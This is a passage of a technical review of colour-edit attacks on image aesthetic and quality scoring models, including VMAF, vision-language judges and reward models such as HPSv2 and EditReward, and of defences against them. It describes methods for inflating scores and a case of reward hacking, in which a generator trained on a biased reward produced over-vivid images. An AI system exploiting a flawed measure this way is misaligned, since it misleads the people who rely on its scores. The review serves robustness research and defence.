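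These explanations could all be true. The gap between noise and filters probably comes largely from the filter's limited control, and the style penalty may well have contributed. NIMA may also have stable colour features, but the success rates alone are poor evidence for them. Zhao and colleagues could have narrowed this down by running the filter on NIMA without the style penalty, at several bounds, and reporting the average drop in score. They could have done this without human ratings, but they would still have needed viewers to judge which drops were mistakes.

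### DA3Attacker

He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested a more recent attack, *DA3Attacker*, on many more aesthetic models, 26 in all. It uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, to alter photos so that aesthetic models misjudge them. The generator contains filters aimed at aesthetic properties and has a restricted and an unrestricted mode. It treats its targets as black boxes, meaning it doesn't use their internal workings. The researchers also proposed four measures of robustness and released 60,000 attacked images with new labels, which developers can use to train their models further.

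He and colleagues report that the attack exposed weaknesses in these models. If colour changes alone were responsible, NIMA's resistance to filters would look specific to one model or experiment. The abstract doesn't show whether they were, because it gives no success rates and doesn't separate colour from other changes. A diffusion model can redraw texture and small details while it recolours a photo. If most of the effect came from texture, the attack would be more like pixel noise than an Instagram filter.

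Comparing it with the earlier experiments would need separate results for each filter and mode, and a test in which the generator may change colours but must keep the original detail. Viewers would also have to confirm that the edits look like ordinary photo editing, since an unrestricted generator could easily go beyond that.

The new labels could be more useful than the attack itself. If people rated the altered images and the originals on the same scale, anyone could compare the change in human ratings with the change in the model's scores for thousands of visible edits. If a model supplied the labels instead, developers who train on them would risk copying its mistakes.

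### Vision-language scorers

There seem to be no published colour-filter attacks on the vision-language scorers of 2025 and 2026. The two experiments with detailed results used older, smaller networks that learned from single photos and their ratings. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how the newer scorers would behave.

Some newer scorers may handle colour edits better because they were trained on them. RED-Aes, by Jia and colleagues, was trained largely on photos paired with edited versions, including colour-graded ones, whereas NIMA's training never involved comparing a photo with a recoloured copy of itself. But ordinary colour grading is a milder test than a search for the most damaging colour curve, and a model can do well on typical edits while failing on rare ones.

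Such a search wouldn't need access to the scorer's internals. When Song and colleagues searched for harmful editing instructions, the only information they used from the classifier was its confidence. An attacker could use an aesthetic score instead and allow only instructions about colour and tone. A study could test plain filters, random settings and a guided search on the same photos and have viewers rate every version. The results would show whether the newer scorers have a problem with colour that NIMA's success rates couldn't reveal.

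## Edits that raise scores without pleasing people

An attacker who uses a colour edit to lower a photo's score also has to keep the photo attractive, and it was hard to do both with the filters tested on NIMA and in MediaEval. Raising a score can be much easier. If a model gives brighter or more saturated pictures a higher score regardless of content, anyone can raise a photo's score by moving one slider. They don't need the model's gradient or even its scores. They only need to know or guess that the slider works.

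### A bias and an attack

A model is biased towards an edit if that edit, at a fixed setting, raises the model's scores by more than it raises people's ratings on most images. An attacker instead looks for the edit that works best on each image. The invented numbers below show the difference. Each is the error defined earlier, the change in the model's score minus the change in people's ratings.

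| Photo | Brighter | More saturated | Best edit for this photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Portrait | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Night street | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Applying either edit to every photo raises the score by 0.2 on average, while choosing an edit for each photo raises it by 0.4. An attack that searches for the best edit for each photo can always do at least as well as the best single edit. Search results therefore overstate the bias, while tests of fixed edits understate how much a search could raise scores.

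A scoring model's bias also matters when nobody is trying to fool it. A photographer who likes strong colours will get better scores than an equally good one who doesn't.

### VMAF and contrast

A well-documented older case comes from video. Netflix's VMAF measure compares a processed video with its original, so it isn't a quality model in the sense used here. But it is still fitted to people's ratings, using a formula that combines several simple measures of how the two videos differ to predict mean opinion scores. Engineers use VMAF to compare codecs, the programs that compress video, so a codec maker has a good reason to raise its codec's scores.

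In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues tried two ordinary adjustments on four videos: unsharp masking, which sharpens a picture by adding contrast at its edges, and histogram equalisation, which spreads tones more evenly between dark and light. A search program tuned the settings for each video. On one video, equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM, the simpler similarity formula, fell from 0.88 to 0.86. On a crowd scene, sharpening didn't raise VMAF and equalisation raised it only a little. No viewers rated the videos, but the researchers compared frames themselves and thought they looked almost the same.

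The search fitted the settings to each video, so this was an attack, though it hinted at a bias. Better evidence of a bias came two years later from the same Moscow laboratory. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tested 618 videos. Their most effective method, which equalises each part of the frame separately, raised VMAF by a median of 50% and by as much as 218.8%. They tuned that method too, but plain histogram equalisation, which has no settings, still raised VMAF by at least 37.9% on a quarter of the videos.

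Siniukov and colleagues also had 114 people compare versions of six videos in pairs, collecting 1,584 answers. Viewers ranked a tone-mapped version, with its range of brightness remapped, above all the others. They ranked the combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which shifts the midtones, last. VMAF rose by similar amounts for both, an average of 37 points for the top-ranked version and 35 for the bottom-ranked one.

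Viewers chose the original over an altered version in 58% of direct comparisons. Siniukov and colleagues take this to mean that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, but viewers could equally have seen the difference and disagreed about which version was better.

### Why more contrast looked like more quality

In a memo for Netflix, Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, traced the problem to two of VMAF's ingredients. The first, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's detail reaches the viewer. For a single small area, and for processing that adds no noise of its own, it comes down to

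fidelity = log₂(1 + g² × r) / log₂(1 + r)

where r is the strength of the original detail compared with the noise in human vision, and g is the factor by which the processing scaled that detail. Take r = 15, which makes the bottom of the fraction 4.

- An untouched copy has g = 1 and a fidelity of 1.
- Compression that weakens the detail to g = 0.7 gives 0.77.
- A contrast boost of 50% has g = 1.5 and gives 1.28.

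The formula doesn't cap the result at 1, so a boosted copy can score as more faithful than a perfect one. The second ingredient, which measures lost detail, can also go above 1 because it includes a rule that detects contrast enhancement and gives full credit for the strengthened detail.

Li's remedy caps g at 1 and puts a similar limit on the second ingredient. Netflix released this as a mode called "no enhancement gain" (NEG). VMAF normally clips its scores at 100, but Li turned clipping off to show the effect on one frame.

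| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF with NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |

On two datasets of compressed video, NEG agreed with human ratings as well as the standard version did. Those ratings don't cover the sharpened and equalised frames, where the two versions differ most. Li accepts that enhancement can please viewers if applied properly, but NEG still gives it a lower score. That is reasonable for comparing codecs, where the aim is to reproduce the original. A model of appeal that did the same would underrate edits that people like, instead of overrating edits that they don't.

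NEG didn't completely remove the weakness either. Siniukov and colleagues used sharpening and gamma correction to raise NEG scores by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%. Netflix has still kept the idea. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) announced a new version of the measure in June 2026, and the new version has NEG built in, according to Fora Soft, a video software company.

### Brightness and vision-language judges

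VMAF's bias was visible in its formulas, but a large vision-language model has no such formula to inspect, so researchers have to edit images and see how the scores change. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, using eight models to judge how well a generated image matches its written instruction.

They generated 500 images, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. Before generating many of them, they changed some details of the instruction, such as asking for four flamingos instead of three, so that some images matched the original instruction well and others badly. The judges then scored each image before and after several edits. The experiment measures bias because every image got the same kinds of edit, with no search for the most effective settings.

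The main results cover five of the scoring models and all five kinds of image, giving 25 average scores for each edit. Brightening raised 22 of them, with changes from −2.2% to +15.8%. Gamma correction raised 23, by up to 15.4%. The percentages look large partly because the starting scores were low. The 15.8% rise was from 0.67 to 0.77, and the largest absolute rise from brightening was 0.29 points.

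Hwang and colleagues also applied a beauty filter to the pictures of people. It raised the average scores from four judges and lowered those from the other four, with changes between −8.3% and +3.8%. The researchers say that most of the openly available models markedly preferred filtered faces. Three of the four openly available models did give higher scores, but by less than 4% on 100 images, which is weak evidence for a general preference.

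People scored how well the unedited images matched their instructions, but not the edited ones. This is less of a problem than it would be for an aesthetic score, because brightening a picture of three flamingos doesn't change how many it shows. The correct score should barely change, so most of the rise is probably error. The experiment is only indirect evidence about aesthetic models, since the judges' task was to check content rather than rate how good the picture looked.

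The judges may have been responding to almost any change in the image, rather than to brightness in particular. For all five kinds of image, a plain black border raised the scores of one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, more than brightening did. Many of the scores were near the bottom of the scale, where almost any change has more room to raise a score than to lower it. Testing darkened images too would help to settle this. If darkening also raised the scores, the judges would be unstable rather than biased towards brightness.

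Hwang and colleagues warned GPT-4.1-mini in the prompt to disregard superficial changes of style, but this didn't help. Brightening raised its scores by 6.2% with the warning and 5.9% without it.

### EditReward and vivid colours

*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to photo editing. EditReward is a reward model for systems that edit photos from written instructions. It predicts how people would rate an edit, given the original photo, the instruction and the result. Wu and colleagues trained it on more than 200,000 pairs of edits. Trained annotators had rated each edit from 1 to 4, separately for how well it followed the instruction and for visual quality, which included how appealing the picture looked.

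The model sometimes gave inflated scores to very bright or saturated edits that people found over-processed. The researchers found this "perceptual bias toward vividness" when they examined the cases where the model's scores differed most from people's. In one example, the model scored an image about 3.8 out of 4, while experts gave it about 2.0 because it was over-saturated and implausible.

People rated the same images as the model, which makes this the most direct of the recent findings, but it is also the least complete. Wu and colleagues say the inflation happens "occasionally" and give no rate. They looked at images that the model had already scored wrongly, and some of those would be vivid by chance. They suspect that the bias comes from the vision-language model that EditReward builds on, which is plausible but untested. Measuring the bias would require raising the saturation of ordinary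 edits in steps and collecting human ratings and model scores at each step.

### HPSv2 and PickScore

Reward models can also differ in which colours they score highly. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of them by using each to train image generators for inpainting, which means filling a gap in a picture. Generators trained with HPSv2, which is based on about 798,000 human choices, produced bright, detailed and colourful fillings, while those trained with PickScore, also based on human choices, produced dimmer, simpler and more muted ones.

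*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, used GPT-4 to score the results for brightness and colour. The table also includes generators trained on an average of all nine reward models.

| Generator | Reward model | Brightness | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Average of nine | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 70.6 |
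| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Average of nine | 76.4 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 69.8 |

The choice of reward model changed the colour score by more than 10 points for BrushNet but by just over one point for FLUX.1 Fill. A bias in a reward model therefore doesn't determine how much the generator will change.

Yuan and colleagues say that HPSv2 favours vivid pictures and PickScore favours muted ones. The evidence is mixed on whether PickScore favours muted pictures or just doesn't favour vivid ones. Training BrushNet with PickScore lowered its HPSv2 score slightly, from 27.51 to 27.32, as expected if PickScore favours muted colour. But the same training raised FLUX.1 Fill's HPSv2 score from 27.48 to 27.53.

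The researchers then looked for the source of the bias in the image pairs the two reward models learned from. GPT-4 scored 1,000 pairs from each dataset. In HPSv2's data, the images people chose scored 4.1 points higher for colour and 1.4 higher for brightness than the ones they rejected. In PickScore's data, the difference was −0.2 for colour and almost exactly zero for brightness. This explains HPSv2's preference quite well, but not why PickScore would favour muted colours, since its data look neutral.

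### Many viewers do like vivid pictures

If the winning images that people chose in HPSv2's data really are more colourful, the model has learned what those people preferred, and it's odd to call that a flaw. The Flickr figures and the ratings of Parraga and colleagues' unedited photos also support this view, as does the VMAF study, in which viewers ranked a tone-mapped video first.

The winning images in HPSv2's data also scored 3.6 points higher for composition, so people may have chosen some of them for their richer detail rather than their colour. But colour probably played some part, and a model that gave vivid pictures a modest bonus would probably agree with most viewers most of the time.

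As colour or contrast edits get stronger, a model trained on ordinary pictures may keep giving them higher scores after people have started to dislike them. EditReward's saturated example fits this pattern, as do the VMAF results. Siniukov and colleagues found that visual quality fell in most cases where the VMAF score rose by more than 50 points.

### How training amplifies a bias

A small bias in a scoring model does little harm when the model only scores existing photos. It does more harm when a developer trains another system to get high scores, because training reinforces whatever raises them.

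Take an automatic retouching tool with a single saturation slider, v. Suppose people like a photo best at v = 10, and their rating falls by 0.001 × (v − 10)² as the slider moves away from there. The scoring model follows their ratings but adds a bonus of 0.02 for each step of saturation. The score is highest where one more step loses as much in rating as it gains in bonus:

0.002 × (v − 10) = 0.02, so v = 20

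The tool learns to give every photo twice the saturation that people want, which lowers their rating by 0.1 points. Doubling the bonus to 0.04 would move the slider to 30 and make the loss four times as large, at 0.4 points.

An image generator has no slider, but it can learn the same habit from examples. Shen and colleagues trained theirs in four steps.

1. The generator fills the same gap 16 times, starting from different random noise.
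2. The reward model scores all 16 results.
3. The highest-scoring result becomes the good example and the lowest-scoring one the bad example.
4. Training makes results like the good example more likely and results like the bad one less likely, with a brake that keeps the generator close to its original version.

No person checks the examples, so any bias in the second step carries over into the fourth. Suppose the score is a result's true quality plus half its vividness, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. The best of 16 results will then be about 0.8 standard deviations more vivid than average, and the worst about 0.8 less vivid. With only two results, each difference shrinks to 0.25. Generating more candidates makes the examples differ more clearly in quality, but it also strengthens the unintended lesson that more vivid colour is better.

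As Shen and colleagues added candidates and training examples in their experiments with HPSv2, scores from that model, PickScore and two other reward models rose, but GPT-4's scores for the same generators fell markedly in the later stages. BrushNet's fillings ended up with harsh light, too much detail and unnaturally vivid colours. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. FLUX.1 Fill, which produced plainer pictures to begin with, looked better after the same training. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so the difference makes sense if people like some extra colour but not too much.

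No viewers rated the HPSv2-trained results. Thirty volunteers did a blind comparison, but of the final generators, which had learned from the average of the reward models. The claim that BrushNet became too vivid is therefore based on GPT-4's scores and the researchers' own judgement. GPT-4 may favour brighter images, since Hwang and colleagues found that brightening usually raised the scores given by two later models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. But that bias would have raised GPT-4's scores for the bright pictures, so the fall in those scores is more convincing.

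A scoring model's bias can also enter training through the data it selects. Wu and colleagues used EditReward to pick the best 20,000 of about 46,000 edited images, then trained an editing model on them. The trained model scored 7.09 on a benchmark, compared with 6.78 for the same model trained on the full set. The selection helped overall, but it may also have let through more over-saturated edits than human selectors would have. Comparing the saturation of the kept and dropped images would be a simple way to check.

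Shen and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging. Every reward model ranks each set of 16 results, and the result with the best average rank becomes the good example. A garish filling that HPSv2 ranks first and PickScore ranks tenth averages 5.5, so it loses to one they rank third and fourth, which averages 3.5. GPT-4 placed the generators trained this way first or second in three of four tests.

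Averaging reward models cancels one model's bias only if others are biased in the opposite direction. After training on the average of nine reward models, BrushNet's colour score was 78.5, about three quarters of the way from its 70.6 with PickScore to its 81.3 with HPSv2, perhaps because several of the nine share some of HPSv2's bias. Yuan and colleagues report that the plain average still led to reward hacking, so they developed a version that calibrates the models against one another before combining them.

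## Defences and what they cover

Besides averaging several reward models, researchers have tried to make individual models harder to fool. Nearly all of this work deals with pixel noise. Some of the resulting defences can't undo a colour edit, and others could do so only by making the model less sensitive to colour in general, including the colours people care about.

### The Guardians benchmark

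In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2025) tested 30 defences against 14 attacks on nine quality models. Seventeen of the defences clean the image before the model scores it, seven retrain the model on attacked images, and six come with a mathematical guarantee. None of the nine models is an aesthetic model.

Only one of the 14 attacks, cAdv, recolours photos, by giving colour hints to a colouring network. Most of the others add noise, and the rest warp the photo, change a few pixels or paste in a patch. The benchmark's lay summary describes the threat as "tiny, invisible tweaks", which fits most of the tests.

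In a 2024 version of the benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues tested 25 defences with seven models on 1,000 photos from KonIQ-10k. Every attack tried to raise the score. In one test the attacker didn't know about the defence, and in the other the attacker could compute gradients through the defence and the model together. The table shows the rank correlation between scores and human ratings after the attack for some of the cleaning methods.

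| Cleaning method | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | – |
| Mirroring the photo | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| JPEG compression (a version with usable gradients) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| DiffPure (adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model) | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FCN filter (trained to undo colour edits) | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Without an attack or a defence, the correlation was 0.75. Mirroring almost restored it when the attacker didn't know about the defence, but was worse than no defence when the attacker could plan for it. Gushchin and colleagues concluded that no defence works in every scenario.

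These figures are averages over all 14 attacks, so a defence could fail completely against colour edits and still have a good average. Suppose a defence keeps the average score change to 5% of the model's range for 13 attacks, but cAdv still changes scores by 60%. Its average is 8.9%, about as good as the best cleaning methods in the benchmark.

### Cleaning the input

Cleaning methods process the photo before the model scores it, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. Blurring, for example, can remove pixel noise but doesn't undo a tone curve edit. If every pixel in a patch of sky has a red value of 100, noise might change the values to a mix of 98s and 102s, which blurring averages back to 100. A tone curve that lifts 100 to 125 changes every pixel in the patch by the same amount, so blurring leaves them all at 125.

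Reducing the number of colours has the same limitation. If a defence rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16, then 98, 100 and 102 all become 96. This removes the noise, but the edited value of 125 becomes 128, so the edit survives.

Mirroring works against noise because the attacker fits the noise to the position of each pixel. A tone curve, however, applies the same rule at every position. Editing a photo and then mirroring it gives the same picture as mirroring it and then editing it, so mirroring leaves the colours just as far from the original.

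Blurring might help if a steep curve lowers a quality score by turning faint grain into speckle, as may have happened in the MediaEval task, because it would remove some of the speckle. But blurring also removes real detail. In the 2024 benchmark, it cut the correlation with human ratings on unattacked photos from 0.75 to 0.57.

*Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 cleaning methods against attacks on a quality model called Linearity, including AdvCF, the colour filter by Zhao and colleagues. After cleaning, the scores of colour-filtered photos differed from those of the original photos by 4% to 21% on average, depending on the method. Cleaning worked better against AdvCF than against the other attacks in the study.

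The same methods also changed the scores of untouched photos by 2% to 24%. The researchers class AdvCF as a weak attack, so the defences probably had little to correct. I wouldn't take the result as evidence that blurring or compression can undo a colour edit that does change the score.

The same study introduced the FCN filter, a small network trained to undo AdvCF by recovering the original colours of 200 photos recoloured with the attack. Its error was about 4% on both colour-filtered and untouched photos, but more than 50% on photos with strong pixel noise. In the 2024 benchmark, it had the lowest correlation of all the cleaning methods when the attacker knew about it.

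Even a perfect version of this filter couldn't distinguish an attack from a photographer's deliberate edit. If someone gives a wedding photo a warm, faded look and the filter restores the original colours, the model scores a different picture from the one posted. The low error on untouched photos doesn't rule out this problem, because the test didn't measure error separately for photos with deliberate colour grading.

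Greyscale conversion weakened most colour attacks on classifiers, but it is unsuitable for aesthetic models because an orange sunset and a sickly green one of the same brightness would get the same score.

A site can score a cleaned copy and still display the original upload, so the copy doesn't have to look good. How good the copy looks is also a poor guide to how well the cleaning worked. The 2024 version of the study lists Real-ESRGAN, a restoration network, among the methods whose results people preferred, yet it was one of the worst at restoring the original score. For a later version, Gushchin, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2025) collected 72,425 comparisons of cleaned photos from 2,897 people.

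### Smoother models

Developers can also train the model itself to react less to small changes. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* does this by penalising large gradients. If noise can change each value by at most ε, the largest possible change in the score is roughly

largest change ≈ ε × ‖∇f(x)‖₁

where ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's entries with their signs ignored. In the earlier example the sum is about 1.5, so noise of one level can move the score by about 1.5 points. Training that halves the sum also halves the damage.

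Calculating the exact penalty is slow for large networks, so the method estimates it. It takes a small step h in the most damaging direction d and adds this penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × ((f(x + h × d) − f(x)) / h)²

A larger λ makes the model more stable but less accurate on ordinary photos.

The researchers tested the training penalty on four quality models, with mixed results. Under a single-step noise attack, the rank correlation between HyperIQA's scores and human ratings was 0.02 with normal training and 0.81 with the penalty. Linearity's correlation rose only from −0.38 to −0.35. On unattacked photos, the penalty lowered HyperIQA's correlation from 0.90 to 0.86 and the other models' by about 0.01. None of the four attacks in the study changed colours.

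The formula assumes that the slope stays constant, which is reasonable only for small changes. Suppose the first level of a warming filter lowers the score by 0.01, and the drop per level grows steadily to 0.11 at level 25. Using the starting slope for all 25 levels gives a total drop of 0.25, but the actual drop is 1.5.

The penalty may also leave a model's response to colour unchanged. Brightening a whole photo by one level might change the score by only 0.01, because most of the 1.5 cancels out. Training could then halve the 1.5 by shrinking only the parts that cancel, and brightening the photo by 30 levels would still change the score by 0.3.

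### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model, then adjusts it to give the right answer on the attacked images. Each round needs new attacks because the old ones stop working as the model changes.

The clearest comparison between noise and colour comes from an object classifier. Zhao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

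| Attack used in training | Accuracy against colour filters | Accuracy against pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 16.5% | – |
| Colour filters | 54.0% | 5.5% |

Training against either attack gave little protection against the other, so a developer who wants protection from both would need to train on both. But the model tested was not a scoring model, so the researchers could reuse the original labels.

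Scoring models have no such fixed label, even when the attack uses visible noise. In the 2024 benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues therefore lowered each attacked photo's rating according to how much the photo differed from the original. Of the versions they tested on two models, the best used SSIM to set the reduction and limited the noise to 2 levels out of 255. This method wouldn't work for colour edits, because SSIM handles them poorly.

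*BiRQA* trains a quality model on attacked images without assigning them new ratings. Half of the images in each batch stay clean and serve as anchors. The training loss penalises the model when it scores an attacked image outside the range between its scores for two anchors, the ones with the nearest human ratings above and below that image's own. Under four noise attacks not used in training, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.83. On clean images, it fell from 0.95 to 0.94.

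This defence works only if the attack barely changes people's opinion of the image, as the researchers assume. If a garish colour edit lowers people's rating of a photo from 6.0 to 4.8, training with anchors at 5.9 and 6.1 would still push the model to score the edited photo near 6.0, which would teach it to ignore ugly colour.

Adversarial training on visible colour edits would therefore need new human ratings, and the edits would keep changing as the model learned. Ten rounds of edits to 10,000 photos, with 30 ratings per edit, would require three million ratings, more than twice as many as KonIQ-10k needed. A fixed set, such as DA3Attacker's relabelled images, would need far fewer ratings but wouldn't cover weaknesses that appeared later in training.

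### Certified smoothing

All the defences described so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Certified smoothing has a guarantee that covers every change up to a certain size. A common version scores many copies of a photo, each with different random noise added, and reports the median score.

Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, set out the rule behind it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ and an attacker moves the photo by a distance of at most ε. The new median must then lie between two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

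lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)
upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If σ and ε are both 0.25, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. So if 16% of the noisy copies score below 5.6 and 16% score above 6.0, no change of that size can move the median outside 5.6 to 6.0. In practice the percentiles come from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

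The distance here is Euclidean, which means the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A colour edit changes nearly every value, so the distance quickly becomes large. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour photo by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives

distance = 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19

A brightness shift of about 13 levels out of 255 is modest, but with σ at 0.25 it amounts to 78 standard deviations. The guarantee's two percentiles are then practically 0 and 100, so it places no useful limit on the score.

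The certified distances in the 2024 benchmark are much smaller. Four methods had average radii of 0.18 to 0.20 on photos of 512 by 384 pixels. Gushchin and colleagues don't state the scale of the pixel values. Even if it runs from 0 to 1, the reading most favourable to the defences, the same brightness adjustment is about 200 times larger than the certified radius. On that scale, a radius of 0.19 would cover a one-level change to about 2,300 of the photo's 589,824 values.

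Those four methods also guarantee only that a photo's score stays within its original band, one of ten that divide the model's range. They still did well against noise, with a rank correlation of up to 0.76 after the attack, though the researchers used only ten images for each attack.

Median smoothing adds noise to a photo, which makes its quality harder to judge. Shumitskaya and colleagues tested plain median smoothing on three quality models and found that the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.66 at a noise level (σ) of 0.1 and about zero at 0.5. *Stochastic BIQA* (2025), by Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, also uses median smoothing, and a version with a specially trained denoiser kept the correlation at 0.70 at a σ of 0.5.

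FS-IQA adds the noise later, to 512 features the network has extracted from the photo. Its correlation stayed at 0.91 at every noise level. But a σ of 0.5 in the features doesn't give the same protection as a σ of 0.5 in the pixels, so comparing the two methods at the same σ isn't an even comparison. FS-IQA converts feature noise to pixel noise by dividing it by the most that the network can amplify a small change to the photo. This is another straight-line estimate, so it can't be relied on for a large colour shift.

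Shumitskaya and colleagues also tested noise much stronger than the guarantee covers. The undefended model's scores rose by up to 60%, while the defended model's scores fell, as they should for a visibly noisier picture. This is encouraging for strong noise, but they didn't test colour edits.

### The cost of ignoring colour

A developer could adapt smoothing to colour filters by randomising the edit instead of the pixels. They would score many copies of a photo, each with a slightly different tone curve, and report the median. The same kind of rule would then limit how far any similar curve could move the score. Smoothing would also make the model less able to tell a good colour grade from a bad one.

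The problem applies to any defence that simply makes a model less sensitive to colour. Suppose an edit changes people's average rating by h, and a flaw in the model adds a further q to its score. The model's score changes by h + q, so its error is q. If a defence multiplies the model's whole response to colour by a factor s, the error becomes

error = s × (h + q) − h

With s at 1 the model is unchanged, and with s at 0 it ignores colour completely. These invented examples show the effect.

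| Edit | Change in rating (h) | Flaw (q) | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = 0.5 | Error at s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve found by an attack | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Well-chosen colour grade | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Strong green cast | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |

Ignoring colour removes the error on the attacked photo but creates errors on the other two. The best setting depends on how common attacks are. A site that is rarely attacked could easily lose more accuracy than it gains by ignoring colour.

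The cost is lower for a quality model but not zero, because over-saturation and colour fringing are technical faults too.

### Learning from edit pairs

A model has to learn which colour changes people like so that it can respond to those without being fooled by others. Training on pairs of edits, as Jia and colleagues did with RED-Aes, is more promising than suppressing colour.

Rewarding the model only for ranking images in the right order avoids the need for an exact rating of every edit, but it doesn't limit how much an edit can change the score. Suppose people rate a photo at 5.8 and a slightly more saturated version at 6.0, while the model gives them 5.8 and 7.0. The model ranks the two correctly but overrates the edited version by one point.

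If the models that labelled the pairs share a bias towards vivid colour, the new scorer could learn it too. And because the main set contains only edits that those models rated as improvements, the scorer could learn to reward signs of editing whether or not the edit helped. Including pairs in which the edit made the image worse would help to prevent this, especially if the edited image looked bright and polished.

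Better results on new collections of photos would not show that this training resists attacks. A model that scores photos correctly under 99% of plausible colour curves would do very well on a test with one random curve per photo. But an attacker who tries 100 random curves on a photo would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that fools the model, and a 95% chance with 300. A guided search would probably need fewer tries.

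Developers could use such a search to improve the scorer's training data. They would run it against the scorer, ask people to compare each original with the edit it found, and add the pairs that the scorer had ranked differently from people. In each round, people would judge only the edits that moved the score most, which is far less work than rating every edit in adversarial training.

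## What this means for automated ranking

How much a scoring error matters depends on what the score is used for. If a phone saves the second-best of 90 nearly identical frames, its owner loses very little. But if a filter drops a whole style of photography from an image generator's training data, the generator may never learn that style.

### Where scores decide what people see

Google's Pixel 3 phone recorded up to 90 frames in the three seconds around each press of the shutter, and saved up to two alternatives to the photo its owner took. Zhang and Hong (2018) explain in *Top Shot on Pixel 3* that the frame score prioritises facial features, such as open eyes, but also includes blur, movement, exposure and white balance. Google's *Get a great photo every time with Top Shot* describes the same automatic choice on the Pixel 10 and later phones. For video, Apple's *Generating high-quality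 thumbnails from videos* gives app developers code that scores about 100 frames and picks the best three. If two frames look alike, the one with the higher score is chosen, even if the scores barely differ.

Microsoft uses an aesthetic model in Bing's image search. The third version's scores depend partly on lightness, contrast, exposure and saturation, so a colour edit could move a photo up or down the results. It is hard to say how far, because the ranking also depends on relevance to the search.

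Developers of image generators use aesthetic scores to choose training data. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a model that predicts how much people would like an image, from 1 to 10. The non-profit LAION ran it on billions of images from the web, and the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on those that scored 5 or higher. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Filter*, part of the company's current data-curation software, also selects images by aesthetic score.

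Researchers also use scores to compare generators and editing methods. Deng and colleagues compared methods that copy the tone of one photo onto another, and one of their results looks like a scoring error caused by colour. On one of their two test sets, a method called CSGO had an average aesthetic score of 0.361, higher than the 0.331 for the reference edits it was supposed to match. They attribute this to CSGO's excessive saturation, which they say the aesthetic model can favour. But on the other, much larger set, CSGO scored well below the reference edits (0.721 against 0.798). CSGO also distorted outlines, so saturation may not fully explain its scores.

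Twenty people compared seven of the other methods. Their ranking had a rank correlation of only about 0.54 with the ranking by aesthetic score. The same two methods were at the top of both rankings, but the method that people ranked last came third by score.

### From a change in score to a change of place

For a small change in score, the number of places an image moves is roughly

places moved ≈ N × p(s) × Δ

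where N is the number of images, Δ is the change in score, and p(s) is the density, meaning the share of images per point of score around the image's own score s.

Take an invented collection of 10,000 photos whose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The density in the middle is 0.399 / 0.7 = 0.57, so a gain of 0.1 moves a photo there by about

10,000 × 0.57 × 0.1 = 570 places

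The same gain moves a photo less where scores are sparse. These figures come from the bell curve itself and are rounded.

| Starting score | Place before | Place after gaining 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5,000 | 4,430 |
| 6.2 | 1,590 | 1,270 |
| 6.9 | 230 | 160 |
| 7.6 | 13 | 8 |

Moving up a few places near the top of the list can determine whether anyone sees a photo, while a jump of 570 places in the middle may change nothing because few people scroll that far. If a site shows 20 photos on its first page, a score gain of 0.1 can lift only the 11 photos in places 21 to 31 onto that page, but they become much more visible. If the site instead accepts photos using a fixed cutoff of 5, about 420 photos score within 0.1 below it, and the same gain would get any of them accepted.

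Photos at the top of a ranked list also tend to be ones the model has overrated. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.36, which together give the 0.7 used above. Errors then account for about 26% of the variance in scores. If a photo scores two points above average, about half a point of that lead is error, on average.

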